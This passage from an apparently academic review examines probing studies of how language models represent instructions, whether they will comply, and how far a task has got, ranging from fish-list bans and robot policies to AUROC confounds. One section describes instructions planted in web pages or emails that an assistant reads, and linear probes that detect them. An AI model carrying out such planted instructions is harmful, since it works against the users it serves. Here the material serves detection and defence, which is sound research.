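These experiments don't refute the single-state view. Rana never tests whether the model encodes the ban correctly when the model breaks it. When the ban lowers the word's probability, the model has evidently registered it, but when the probability barely moves, the model may have misread or ignored it. The prompts also contain competing demands, as conflicting system and user messages do. If the model must answer "What is the capital of France?" in one word and "Paris" is banned, saying "Paris" breaks the ban but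 answers the question. A defender of the single-state view could explain this failure without a separate intent to comply, by saying that the representation of the ban is itself a push against the word and that a stronger push toward the word outweighs it.

### Instructions planted in documents

An assistant that reads web pages or emails may come across instructions that it should understand but not carry out. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) train probes to detect such instructions. The model receives a user's task and then a retrieved text, which may contain a planted instruction. The researchers record the activation at the last token after the model has read the task, and again after it has also read the text. A linear probe uses the difference between the two activations to classify whether the text contains a planted instruction. In each of six models, the probe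 for the best layer has an AUROC of at least 0.99, including on kinds of instruction absent from training.

The labels record whether the text contains a planted instruction, not whether the model follows it. Abdelnabi and colleagues also trained a small network to measure how far a text moves the activations away from the user's task. When they had GPT-4 check which planted instructions the model carried out, the distances were similar whether or not the model had followed the instruction. They regard this as an advantage for security, because detecting an instruction is easier than predicting whether an attack will succeed. The result also fits the idea that a model can register an instruction without being disposed to follow it. But some other feature of the activations might still predict whether the model will follow it.

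The detectors seem to respond to more than the presence of a command. In one test, every text contains a question, either addressed to the model or included in the prose with a phrase such as "you may be wondering". The linear probe separates the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.577 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 23. In another test, Mixtral summarises 1,000 chat conversations, which are full of instructions meant for a different assistant. With firmer wording in the prompt to ignore those instructions, the average distance falls from 1.15 to 0.54, compared with 0.55 for clean texts and 1.57 for texts with planted instructions.

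Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that their method detects instructions the model is likely to attend to. If so, the activations represent that an instruction applies to the model, whether or not the model follows it, which is something between content and compliance. But a firmer prompt also describes the conversation in more detail before the model reads it, so reading the conversation may simply change the activations less.

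The researchers normally end each prompt by asking the model which requests it is about to execute, so the activations may also reflect the start of an answer to that question. In Mistral 7B, though, probes trained on single layers worked equally well without the question.

### Robots that reach for the wrong object

This kind of failure is easy to see in robots, because an arm reaches either for the object the user named or for a different one. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests four robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In many robot datasets, a given scene nearly always goes with the same task, so a policy can succeed without using the instruction. The researchers keep the scene fixed and change the instruction to name another object visible and within reach.

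In simulation, the policies go for the newly named object in 0.5 to 13.0% of trials and for the original one in 86.5 to 98.3%. On physical robots, two of the policies go for the newly named object in 10.8% and 4.2% of trials. Yet linear probes on these two policies identify the named object almost perfectly.

The contrast is less surprising given that the probes read the average activation over the instruction's own tokens, which include the object's name. Recovering "BBQ sauce" from those tokens shows that the policy encodes the wording, but not that it has connected the words with a bottle on the table. The policies don't ignore language altogether. When the researchers replace the whole instruction with a random sentence, one policy's success rate on a set of tasks falls from 98.0% to 11.7%. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause of the failures.

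*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for that missing connection in policies built on video-generation models. The researchers train a probe on the activation for each small patch of the camera image to predict whether the patch belongs to the object named in the instruction. In a policy that tends to ignore instructions, the probe's accuracy averages 51.5% across layers and components, where guessing would give 50%. In a copy that the researchers trained to follow instructions, the average is 77.5%. By this measure, the first policy's image-patch activations barely represented which object the instruction named.

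To isolate what little signal there is, Ji and colleagues compare two instructions for the same scene. Under the instruction to pick up object A, they subtract the activation on object B from the activation on object A, and call the result Δ_A. They do the same subtraction under the instruction to pick up B, which gives Δ_B. The appearance of the objects and the policy's habitual preference contribute equally to both, so they cancel in

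I = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / 2

which leaves the part that depends on the instruction. When the researchers multiply I by 32 and add it to the patches of the named object, the success rate rises from 3.8% to 53.0%. The robot reaches the right object in 80.0% of trials, up from 7.0%. Shifting the component associated with the habitual object onto the named one works about as well, with a success rate of 50.8%.

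Ji and colleagues conclude that the policy represents the target correctly, but too weakly to overcome its habit. The steering result alone doesn't establish this, because the researchers have to know where the named object is before they can add the vector there, which gives the policy part of the answer. They also add the vector at a strength far outside the normal range.

Their training experiment avoids both problems. They train the policy to make the named object easier for a linear probe to locate, using images labelled with the object's position but no demonstrations of picking it up. They then remove the probe. Success on the full benchmark rises from 5.1% to 65.1%, even though the policy now has to find the object itself. At one layer, the average instruction signal grows from 3.4 to 14.1, while its direction stays nearly the same. The component associated with the habitual object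 shrinks only from 26.1 to 22.9.

These results fit the single-state view well. Strengthening the instruction's content was enough to produce compliance in most trials, and nothing suggests that a separate intent was missing. But such policies get little or no training in refusing requests or reporting instructions meant for someone else, so a separate state would be less useful to them than to a chat model.

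### Is the content too weak, or in the wrong form?

The robot results suggest that in all these cases, the model may have encoded the instruction too weakly for later layers to act on, or in a form they can't use. Failed compliance would then be a problem with how the model represents content, and no separate state would be needed to explain it.

A weak harmfulness signal can't explain why a model refuses a request, because adding the harmfulness vector makes refusal more likely. Refusals normally result from a strong signal. A weak signal might explain why a model accepts some harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues show that the model's representations of these requests lie closer to those of other harmful requests than to those of harmless ones, but they could still lie further from the centre of the harmful group than those of refused requests. Comparing accepted and refused requests with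 equally strong harmfulness signals would show whether something other than signal strength affects whether the model refuses.

The reply also needs a measure of strength that doesn't depend on the outcome. If "too weak" means "not strong enough to produce compliance", the explanation is true of every failure and predicts nothing. Ji and colleagues provide such a measure, and compliance rises when the signal grows. The brain-imaging study also used one and found that the signal did not weaken under the harder rules. Rana measures only how a ban affects the forbidden word, so Rana's experiments can't distinguish a weak representation from a strong one that the model doesn't use.

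*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) provides better evidence that information can be present in the wrong form. It tests whether eight language models can classify geometric constraints, such as two elements coinciding. Linear probes on the models' activations reach F1 scores between 0.683 and 0.725, where 1 is perfect, while the models' own answers score between 0.028 and 0.344. Some of the gap comes from a preference for certain labels, since one model gives the same answer 99.8% of the time, but correcting for this raises the models' scores only to between 0.142 and 0.380. However, the probes learn from labelled examples, so they may have learned a classification that the models never make. The task also involves identifying facts rather than following instructions.

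The closest parallel for instructions is the distinction Opiełka and colleagues draw between concept vectors and function vectors. A model with only the concept vector for a task would represent the task's meaning in a form that doesn't drive its answer.

But explaining failures this way means giving up much of the single-state view, because it implies that a model can encode an instruction's content without being disposed to follow it, and that a further step turns that content into something that produces action. That step may work separately for each instruction, in which case a failure resembles a lack of competence, or one state may control it for many instructions, as an intent to comply would.

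The refusal vector is the closest candidate in these studies because it affects many different requests. But it works by making the model decline a request, and a model that writes "salmon" on line eight hasn't declined the request.

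## Representing how far the task has got

A model that understands a request and sets out to follow it still has to complete it. When listing ten fish, for example, it has to avoid repeats and stop after the tenth. Researchers call this execution, but they also use the word for something that happens within a single token.

The layer at which the model begins to compute the answer does not necessarily show how much of the response it has completed. Every token passes through all the model's layers, so the computation may start at the same layer on line three of the list as on line six, even though the model has got further by line six.

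### The layer where the answer begins

In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) study three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to find the layer where this computation begins. One task lists two fields with their values, such as "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and asks for the value of one field. They run two prompts that differ only in the field requested. They then copy the activation at that field's name from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and record how often the answer changes to match the copied name (the flip rate).

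The flip rate is high in the early layers and falls almost to zero after a certain layer. Pola and Balasubramanian fit a single step to each curve and take the layer where the curve drops as the onset of instruction following. Patching the last token before the answer instead has no effect before the onset and a growing effect after it. Information about the request therefore seems to move from the field's name to the position where the model produces its answer.

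The researchers conclude that later layers carry out the instruction without going back to its wording. But the drop shows only when the model stops depending on the activation at the field's name, and computation could begin earlier or later. They also test two-step tasks, such as finding a field's value and returning its first letter, and the onset stays at about the same layer. This is less informative than it looks, because the word they change matters only to the first step. Their control, which patches text that is the same in both prompts, never flips the answer. It couldn't, because that text comes before the instruction, so causal masking makes its activations identical in both runs.

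All the answers are one word long, so these curves concern how the content of an instruction reaches the output. They can't show whether a model tracks its progress through a longer response.

### Four measures of progress

Suppose a model is asked to list different fish, none of them salmon, and has written six lines. The table shows four things we could measure.

| Request and first six lines | Lines written | Different fish named | Salmon avoided so far | Fish still to name |
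|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fish: cod, tuna, herring, eel, pike, carp | 6 | 6 | Yes | 4 |
| Ten fish: cod, tuna, herring, eel, cod, carp | 6 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Ten fish: cod, tuna, salmon, eel, pike, carp | 6 | 6 | No | 4 |
| Twelve fish: cod, tuna, herring, eel, pike, carp | 6 | 6 | Yes | 6 |

The number of lines written so far measures position in the text and doesn't depend on the request. The number of different fish listed measures steps completed, which requires some idea of what counts as a step. Whether the list has avoided salmon so far depends on the user's ban on salmon, and a probe can learn to detect this from responses that were supplied to the model rather than generated by it. Only the number of fish still to be listed depends on how many the user asked for.

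In ordinary responses these quantities change together, so a probe trained to predict one may be detecting another. It may also be detecting remaining length, the number of tokens the model will write before it stops. Like compliance propensity, remaining length describes what the model will do, and it can differ from remaining work, which is what the instruction still requires. If the model is going to stop after line eight, then at the end of line six it has two lines left to write but four fish left to name.

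### A plan with a clock, or an updated estimate

Merzouk and colleagues study remaining length in Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. Their seven sets of prompts include counting up, counting down, trivia and several kinds of maths and reasoning problem. At each token of a response, they compare three predictions of how many tokens are left:

- A constant, the median for that set of prompts.
- A countdown. One probe reads the last token of the prompt and estimates the length of the whole response, and the prediction then falls by one with every token.
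- A per-token probe, which makes a new estimate from the activations at each position.

Suppose the probe at the end of the prompt predicts 40 tokens, but the model digresses and writes 60. The countdown reaches zero with 20 tokens still to come. A per-token probe could raise its estimate when the digression starts, if the activations reflect the change. If the activations contained only an initial plan and a count of the tokens written so far, the per-token probe would have no extra information to use. The table gives the average error in tokens for four of the 20 combinations of model and prompts.

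| Model and prompts | Constant | Countdown | Per-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, school maths | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Llama, counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Mistral, counting up | 197.5 | 137.8 | 69.5 |
| Olmo, long reasoning problems | 219.0 | 191.8 | 196.0 |

The per-token probe beats the constant in all 20 combinations. It beats the countdown by more than a token in 13, including all six for Mistral, is within a token of it in two, and does worse in five. Merzouk and colleagues conclude that in most cases the model revises its estimate as it writes.

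Some of this advantage may come from the amount of training data. The countdown's probe is trained on one activation per response, while the per-token probe is trained on every token and may simply recover the original plan more accurately. Mistral's results on counting up suggest this, because the per-token probe halves the error even though the prompt fixes the length of the response and there should be nothing to revise.

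The school maths results are better evidence of revision because the response length isn't fixed. When the researchers ran each problem through Llama ten times, a typical response differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens. A countdown can't account for that variation. The per-token probe is seven tokens more accurate on average, which fits the idea that the later activations carry information about how the response is developing. Even the initial estimate may depend a lot on the prompt's surface features, since a simple model that uses only the prompt's words and length achieves about half the prompt-end probe's improvement over the constant.

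### The jump at "Wait"

The work remaining can increase when a model finds a mistake and starts again, whereas a countdown can only fall. Merzouk and colleagues therefore look at the word "Wait" in Qwen3-4B's answers to school maths problems. Across its 55 occurrences, the per-token probe's estimate rises by an average of 72.8 tokens, compared with a fall of 0.7 at comparable positions in other responses.

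They point out that the probe may be responding to the word "Wait" itself. In the training data, "Wait" usually comes before a lot more text, so a probe could learn to add about 70 tokens whenever the word appears. The matched positions don't rule this out because they contain other words. The estimates are also poor in the responses where "Wait" occurs. In one example, the estimate jumps from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remain.

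*ROM* (2026) uses the kind of control that the "Wait" result lacks. It trains a probe on Qwen3-8B to detect when useful reasoning gives way to redundant reasoning. A classifier given only the position does no better than chance, and one given single words and word pairs reaches 63.4% accuracy. After the researchers remove what those words can predict, the probe on the activations still reaches 84.6%. A similar test for "Wait" would compare retractions with sentences such as "Wait times averaged ten minutes", where the word doesn't signal more work.

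Merzouk and colleagues also steer with their probe's direction. When Llama answers school maths questions, subtracting the direction at layer 24 shortens the average response from 227 tokens to 155, and adding it lengthens the response to 283. They chose the layer and the range of strengths after trying several, and didn't test a random direction or measure whether the answers stayed correct. The direction may change the model's estimate of what remains, but it could also make the model wordier or less likely to end its turn. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds individual units in the lower layers that also control length, and people who rated the texts found them no less informative. A state that controls length without affecting the substance seems more like a setting for verbosity than a record of unfinished work.

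### Counting characters to the end of a line

The best-understood example of a model comparing its progress with a limit is predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. When prose is wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model puts the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line, although it receives tokens rather than characters and isn't told the width.

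In their main example the width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters and only eight remain, so the model starts a new line. Gurnee and colleagues trace this to four steps:

1. Attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, which gives a running character count.
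2. At each line break, the model records the width of the line that has just ended.
3. Further attention heads compare the count with the width. Each is most sensitive at a different distance from the limit, and their combined output gives an estimate of the characters remaining.
4. Late in the model, features that favour a line break become active if the predicted next word is too long for the space.

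A linear probe recovers the running count almost perfectly after layer 1, but the interventions make this case convincing. The count occupies a six-dimensional part of the residual stream. Deleting that part makes the model much worse at predicting line breaks and hardly worse at predicting anything else. Replacing the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for a different count changes the model's line-break predictions accordingly. The researchers ran the same two tests on the number of characters remaining, with similar results.

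The model can also miscount. Records of code changes use "@@" as a marker, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line draws those heads away from the previous line break and disrupts the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect. The count comes close to meeting all three of Harding's conditions, since the activations carry it, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. Her test for error would also require correcting the count after inserting "@@" and checking that the model predicts the line break again.

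Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find this mechanism with probes and patching but made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for a mixture of position and line width, which the model represents separately. Someone who trains a probe for "60% finished" could make the same mistake if the model represents "six done" and "ten requested" but not the ratio.

### Keeping count, or looking back

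Counting items is closer to the fish example. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask models to count records about cities scattered through about 10,000 tokens of text. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B list the records one by one, then give the total. To test whether the models internally track their position in the list, the researchers use lists without numbers and copy the activations from one item onto the item before it.

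If the sixth item's activations replace the fifth's, a model that relies on them should skip the sixth record and continue with the seventh. Qwen skips a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers copy an item's own activations back onto it, Qwen skips a record in none of its trials and Gemma in two. After nearly every successful skip, the model continues to the following record without further patching.

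So the copied activations determine where the model resumes, but they needn't contain a number. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the activations also carry the content of the record, so the model could be finding the record after Lisbon, for example, rather than record seven. That would be enough for working through a text in order, but a model that has just written "carp" couldn't determine from that word alone how many fish it has named.

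With thinking switched off, the activation at the end of each record roughly indicates how many records have appeared so far, even when nobody has asked for a count. A classifier picks the right number out of ten in 46% of cases for Qwen and 40% for Gemma. Deleting the opening sentences that explain the task leaves the average activations for each number in almost the same arrangement. The question at the end of the prompt can't affect these activations, because it comes after the records. The models may number repeated items automatically, or the classifier may rely partly on position in the text, which also increases with each record.

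A model might also work out the current state only when it needs to, without keeping a running record. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give models a description of objects in seven boxes, followed by changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and a question about what one box contains. In CodeLlama-13B, at the last token of the text, probes for where each mentioned object is are right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object is in the box in question are right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers also do not find up-to-date contents at the sentences that describe the changes. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts from the text once it knows which box matters.

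A model writing a fish list could do the same at the end of each line by attending to the fish above. Its progress would then be decodable at the line breaks, and perhaps only there, so a probe's failure mid-line wouldn't show that the model was failing to track its progress. A successful probe doesn't guarantee a correct response either. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tests chat models on short lists and finds that a linear probe can usually recover the true number of items even when the model gives the wrong one.

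### Progress through a chain of reasoning

Nobody knows in advance how many steps a model will take on a difficult problem. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* uses probes to predict the model's position as a share of the final length, divided into ten stages. On three small models, the probes choose the right stage 27 to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy falls to between 13 and 25% on reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens, which the training data excluded.

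The paper cautions that the probes may be using position and expected length, and its comparisons support this. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, estimating progress by dividing the current position by the average length of responses to the same set of problems gives an average error of 18.5 percentage points, compared with 15.7 for the best probe. On the long responses, the estimate's error is 31.7 points and the probe's is 32.0. A probe that has mostly learned position would be expected to do poorly on long responses, because most of the training examples were nearly finished at token 12,000, while a response of 30,000 tokens is less than halfway through.

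Part of the error is unavoidable, because the length of the remaining reasoning isn't yet fixed. To estimate how much, the researchers stop the reasoning at various points and generate eight continuations from each. The fraction completed at the stopping point varies across continuations by an average of 6.5 percentage points for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 2.7 for the largest, Qwen3-4B. Both figures are well below the error of the best model the researchers trained to report its own progress, which is off by 16 points on maths problems.

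Two other studies make stronger claims. Rufail, Huang and colleagues, in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, find a pattern in the activations that completes exactly one turn over a chain of reasoning, whether the task is simple arithmetic or school maths. But activations that drift steadily as a text gets longer can also trace smooth curves, so the pattern needn't measure progress on the problem. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, steer a model to change its apparent progress, which shortens its reasoning, in some cases by a factor of six with the same correct answer. But a vector that only made the model more likely to finish could have the same effect without representing how much of the problem is solved.

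### A navigation agent's next moves

The probes so far estimate an amount, but a model could also represent what work remains. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, look for this in GPT-OSS-20B as it navigates to a goal square on a grid. The model receives the whole grid as text, reasons, and chooses one move at a time. The researchers train a small network to predict the model's next ten moves from a few activations, taken just before or just after the reasoning.

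The network predicts the next move correctly in 41.5% of cases from activations before the reasoning, and in 66.5% from activations after it. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning give better predictions, although only 7.3% of the predicted five-move sequences are entirely right. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations away from the longer route and towards the immediate choice. They also find that information about the layout of the grid is harder to recover after the reasoning.

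Random guessing, which would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, is an easy baseline to beat. On an open grid with the goal to the upper right, every sensible move is up or right, so anyone who knows the direction of the goal will guess many sequences correctly. The researchers also worry that their network might be solving the maze by itself. They find that larger networks don't consistently predict better, which makes this less likely but doesn't test whether the activations contain more than a general direction.

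The model may also have no need to store a route, because it is given the grid again before every move and could work out a similar path each time. Its later moves would then be predictable from the first activation without depending on it. In preliminary tests, the researchers patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was on a different square. Patching one layer at a time at the template tokens, where the probes read, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the move. The upcoming moves are partly decodable, but there is no evidence yet that the model uses this information as a plan.

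### Ten fish or twelve

If the request changes from ten fish to twelve and the first six lines stay the same, a representation of the remaining work should change from four fish to six.

Merzouk and colleagues' counting task contains almost exactly this change. They ask models to count from 0 to n, for every n up to 300. When the model reaches 50, the response so far is identical whether the target is 60 or 300. Llama's longest count takes about 600 tokens. If a predictor sees only the first t tokens of a response, the count could end anywhere from token t to token 600, so its best guess is off by (600 − t)/4 tokens on average. Averaged over all positions in all the responses, the smallest error such a predictor could achieve is about 100 tokens. The per-token probe's error is 34 tokens, so the activations in the middle of the count must carry information about the number requested.

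But the activations may carry this information only as content. The work remaining is the target minus the current number, and a linear probe can subtract. If an activation encoded "60" in one direction and "50" in another, the probe could output the difference even if the model never computed it. A probe trained on counting down, where the current number is the amount left, shows how easily something similar can happen. When applied to counting up, it is off by 184 tokens on average, much worse than predicting a constant. The error would be about 200 if it simply output the current number as the amount left.

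In the line-breaking case, the model does compute how many characters remain before the line limit. A line with 42 characters has more room left if the earlier lines were longer, and changing the model's estimate of the characters remaining changes what it writes. However, the model infers the limit from the text, and no one has told it to follow that limit. The experiment would be much closer to instruction following if the prompt said "Wrap every line at 50 characters" and the earlier lines gave no clue.

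Even then, a model might not represent the remaining work throughout the task. The heads that compare the count with the line width respond mainly when the count is near the limit. A model listing ten fish could likewise start comparing its count with the target only at line nine or ten. On line six, its activations might encode "ten requested" and "six named" but not "four left", and it would still stop in the right place.

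## How probing studies mistake one reading for another

Two probing studies seem to disagree about when a model's activations show whether it will follow an instruction. Heo and colleagues predict compliance before the model writes its first word. On tasks absent from the training data, their probes have an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88, depending on the model. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) find that probes do no better than chance before the response begins but reach 85 to 95% accuracy during it. They conclude that models monitor their compliance while writing rather than planning it in advance.

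Neither result shows whether models plan to comply. The probes in the first study may be detecting what kind of instruction the prompt contains, and the second study's design guarantees that accuracy is at chance before the response begins.

### Predicting compliance from the prompt

Heo and colleagues combined 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a CV, with five types of instruction, such as including a keyword or leaving one out. They adapted the instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of requests that a program can check. Four chat models answered the prompts, and the researchers trained linear probes on activations from the end of each prompt to predict which answers would pass the check.

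The probes predicted compliance on held-out tasks with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88. When a whole type of instruction was left out of training, their AUROC on that type fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The researchers use the name "instruction-following dimension" for the direction that a probe learns. Adding it to the activations raised compliance by a few percentage points, more than random directions did, without making the responses worse. They also found that the dimension was more closely linked to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction.

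Rocchetti and Ferrara object to the labels because IFEval checks the instruction separately from the rest of the request. A response can therefore pass without doing what the user asked. For example, if the user asks for a list of ten fish with the instruction "never mention salmon", a poem about the sea can pass.

### A probe that knows only the type

A more basic problem is that a probe could get Heo and colleagues' pattern of results by detecting only the type of instruction. Suppose a model follows instructions of type A in 90 of 100 responses and instructions of type B in 30 of 100. The probe gives all type A prompts one score and all type B prompts a single lower score. To calculate its AUROC, we pair each of the 120 successes with each of the 80 failures and count a tie as half.

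| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Type B | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Type B | Type A | 30 × 10 = 300 | 0 |
| Type A | Type A | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 |
| Type B | Type B | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 1,050 |
| Total | | 9,600 | 7,800 |

Across both types of instruction, the probe's AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or 0.81. Testing on new tasks gives the same result, because the probe ignores the task. Within either type, the probe gives every prompt the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. Holding out one type also gives 0.5, because all the test prompts then belong to that type.

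This explanation works only if the AUROC for new tasks compares successes of one type with failures of another. If the researchers calculated it separately for each type, a probe that detects only the type would score 0.5 on new tasks too, and their figures would show that the activations distinguish between prompts of the same type.

The types must also differ enough in how often the model follows them. If the model complies with 60% of prompts overall, and the prompts are split evenly between two types, a type-only probe can reach 0.74 only if the compliance rates are about 83% and 37%. A score of 0.88 would require rates of about 96% and 24%. The first gap seems plausible for instructions as different as including one word and repeating another five times. The second is extreme, so a probe that scores 0.88 is probably detecting more than instruction type, unless the model nearly always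 follows some types and rarely follows others.

Chance performance on a new type of instruction doesn't prove that the probes detect the type, either. A model could encode a separate forecast for each type in a different direction, and a probe trained on the other types would miss the forecast for the new one.

The link to phrasing doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Instructions of one type tend to share stock phrases, so a probe that detects wording can also identify the type. Wording can also affect compliance, as Farajidizaji and Raina found when they rephrased the same instruction. A probe might therefore predict compliance quite well from the prompt's wording, which is part of its content.

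Heo and colleagues' results support the claim that prompt activations carry information correlated with how likely the model is to comply. The activations may encode that likelihood itself or only features of the prompt that correlate with it. The steering gains show that the direction affects some responses, but they don't show which of the things it encodes causes the effect.

### Responses that came from somewhere else

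Rocchetti and Ferrara study nine tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. Some tasks concern form, such as writing a sentence with a given number of words or describing something in JSON. Others concern meaning or style, such as writing a positive review or a formal text. Each task has five prompt templates and several options. In the word-count task, for example, the options are the numbers from 2 to 21.

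The researchers supplied the responses, which they collected from four language models and from existing sources, including news articles and film reviews. They ran each prompt and response through the model in a single pass and recorded the activations. Half the examples are failures. To keep these fluent, the researchers used correct responses to other versions of the request. For example, a 20-word sentence that correctly answers one prompt counts as a failure after a prompt that asks for five words.

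Separate probes were trained for the template tokens before the response, the response itself, and the token that ends it. Accuracy is about 50% at the template tokens, rises sharply when the response begins, and peaks at the final token.

The design limits any probe at the template tokens to chance accuracy. Suppose a prompt asks for five words, and the researchers follow it with a five-word sentence in one example and a 20-word sentence in another. Because of causal masking, the activations before the response are identical in both examples, yet one is labeled "success" and the other "failure". If each prompt has as many successes as failures, no probe on these activations can be right more than half the time.

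The experiment can't detect planning even if it occurs. A model with a perfect plan to write five words would give the same result, because the label describes a sentence the researchers chose, not the one the model was about to write.

More flexible probes wouldn't help, because no probe can tell identical activations apart. This also applies to the small neural networks that Rocchetti and Ferrara trained alongside their linear probes. Flexible probes do sometimes find what linear ones miss. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), for example, a small neural network predicts the success of GPT-OSS-20B with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a linear probe.

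### Fitting the request, or monitoring it

The high accuracy during the response does show that, as the model reads the supplied text, its activations carry information about whether that text fits the request. This information is part of the execution state, like whether a list has avoided salmon so far.

Rocchetti and Ferrara call this "dynamic monitoring", which suggests that the model uses the information to keep its response consistent with the instruction. But a model can't change a response supplied to it, and they don't test whether it would correct one of its own. The probes may instead be detecting surprise, since a hostile review is unlikely after a request for a positive one. Probes trained on one task often do poorly on another, which is evidence against a single general signal of surprise. However, surprise at a wrong word might also look different in the activations from surprise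 at a wrong tone.

Some probes may also depend on how the researchers assembled the examples. Including a word and excluding a word require the same comparison between prompt and response, with the labels reversed. A probe that detects this comparison should therefore be equally accurate on both tasks if the sentences are the same. Averaged over layers, positions and types of probe, accuracy is 83% for exclusion and 73% for inclusion in Gemma, and 83% and 68% in Qwen. Exclusion also becomes easy to decode in the first few layers, and inclusion only much later. The sentences in the two sets probably differ in some other way that helps the exclusion probes.

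Accuracy is also oddly high early in the response, when many violations have yet to occur. Nobody can tell from the first word of a supplied sentence whether it will have five words or 20, unless short and long sentences differ in style. If the probes for word count do well that early, they are using something other than the count. Accuracy peaks at the final token, where Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that the model may verify the finished response. But the peak needs no special explanation, because the final token is the only position from which the whole response is visible.

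Their second conclusion is that models have no universal mechanism for satisfying constraints. A general probe trained on all nine tasks averages 72% in Llama, while the probes for single tasks average between 69 and 82%. They also delete the directions that one task's probe relies on and measure how much accuracy another task's probe loses. The losses vary unevenly between tasks, and deleting the general probe's directions barely lowers the accuracy of most of the other probes.

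They describe these deletions as causal, but they measure the accuracy of a probe. This tests whether two tasks share decodable information, not whether the model uses any of it. The experiment also could not find an intent to comply that worked across tasks. Such an intent would arise from the prompt and be present before both successes and failures, so training a probe to tell them apart would not select for it.

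The two studies are compatible. Heo and colleagues compare prompts that led to compliance with prompts that didn't, so their probes can use any difference between the prompts. Rocchetti and Ferrara pair each prompt with both outcomes, which prevents their probes from using those differences but also makes it impossible to find a forecast of compliance. Both sets of results could come from a model that planned its compliance or from one that didn't.

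### The same mistake with difficult problems

The type-only problem also arises, on a larger scale, in research on predicting whether a model will answer correctly, where the probe can detect which problem the model is working on. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed a published probe that predicts correctness very early in a model's reasoning. After four tokens, the probe has an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, but 0.496 when ranking attempts at the same problem. On 192,000 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that uses nothing from the attempt itself reaches 0.873.

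Bulut splits the overall score into two parts:

AUROC (pooled) = λ × AUROC (within problems) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (between problems)

Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example with types A and B, if we treat each type as a problem, both attempts are of the same type in 3,000 of the 9,600 pairs, so λ is 0.31 and the ties lower the score noticeably. With hundreds of problems, λ is close to zero and comparisons within problems hardly affect the pooled score. If the data contain only one attempt per problem, λ is zero.

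*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that about 99% of the pairs in its data compare different questions. The AUROC of one measure of the model's certainty falls from 0.80 overall to 0.58 on pairs from the same question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) likewise finds a sharp drop when probes rank attempts at the same question.

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) look for the same effect in AI coding agents. They have two models attempt each of 500 tasks ten times, and apply linear probes to the activations after one, three, five and ten turns. Within a task, the average AUROC is 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. Yet probes on the same activations can identify the code repository almost perfectly, and some repositories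 may contain harder tasks.

A weak signal about the individual run may still exist. For one model, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues can rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not one of 0.53. Predictors that read an agent's visible actions also improve as the run goes on. For one set of agents built on Llama models, the predictors' within-task AUROC rises from 0.51 after the first turn to 0.60 after the tenth. Failures tend to be easier to predict in weaker models than in stronger ones.

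Even when the task is held fixed, differences between models can confound the results if the data mix several models. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) compares attempts by different coding agents at the same software issue. The model's identity alone predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.72, while predictors based on the attempt itself reach 0.60 to 0.61. Adding those predictors to the model's identity doesn't improve the predictions.

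These studies show that a probe can reach a pooled AUROC within Heo and colleagues' range when most or all of its success comes from recognising the problem. They concern correct answers and working code, though, so they don't show what Heo and colleagues' probes detected. For a probe that reads only the prompt, the relevant comparison is between different prompts that contain the same type of instruction.

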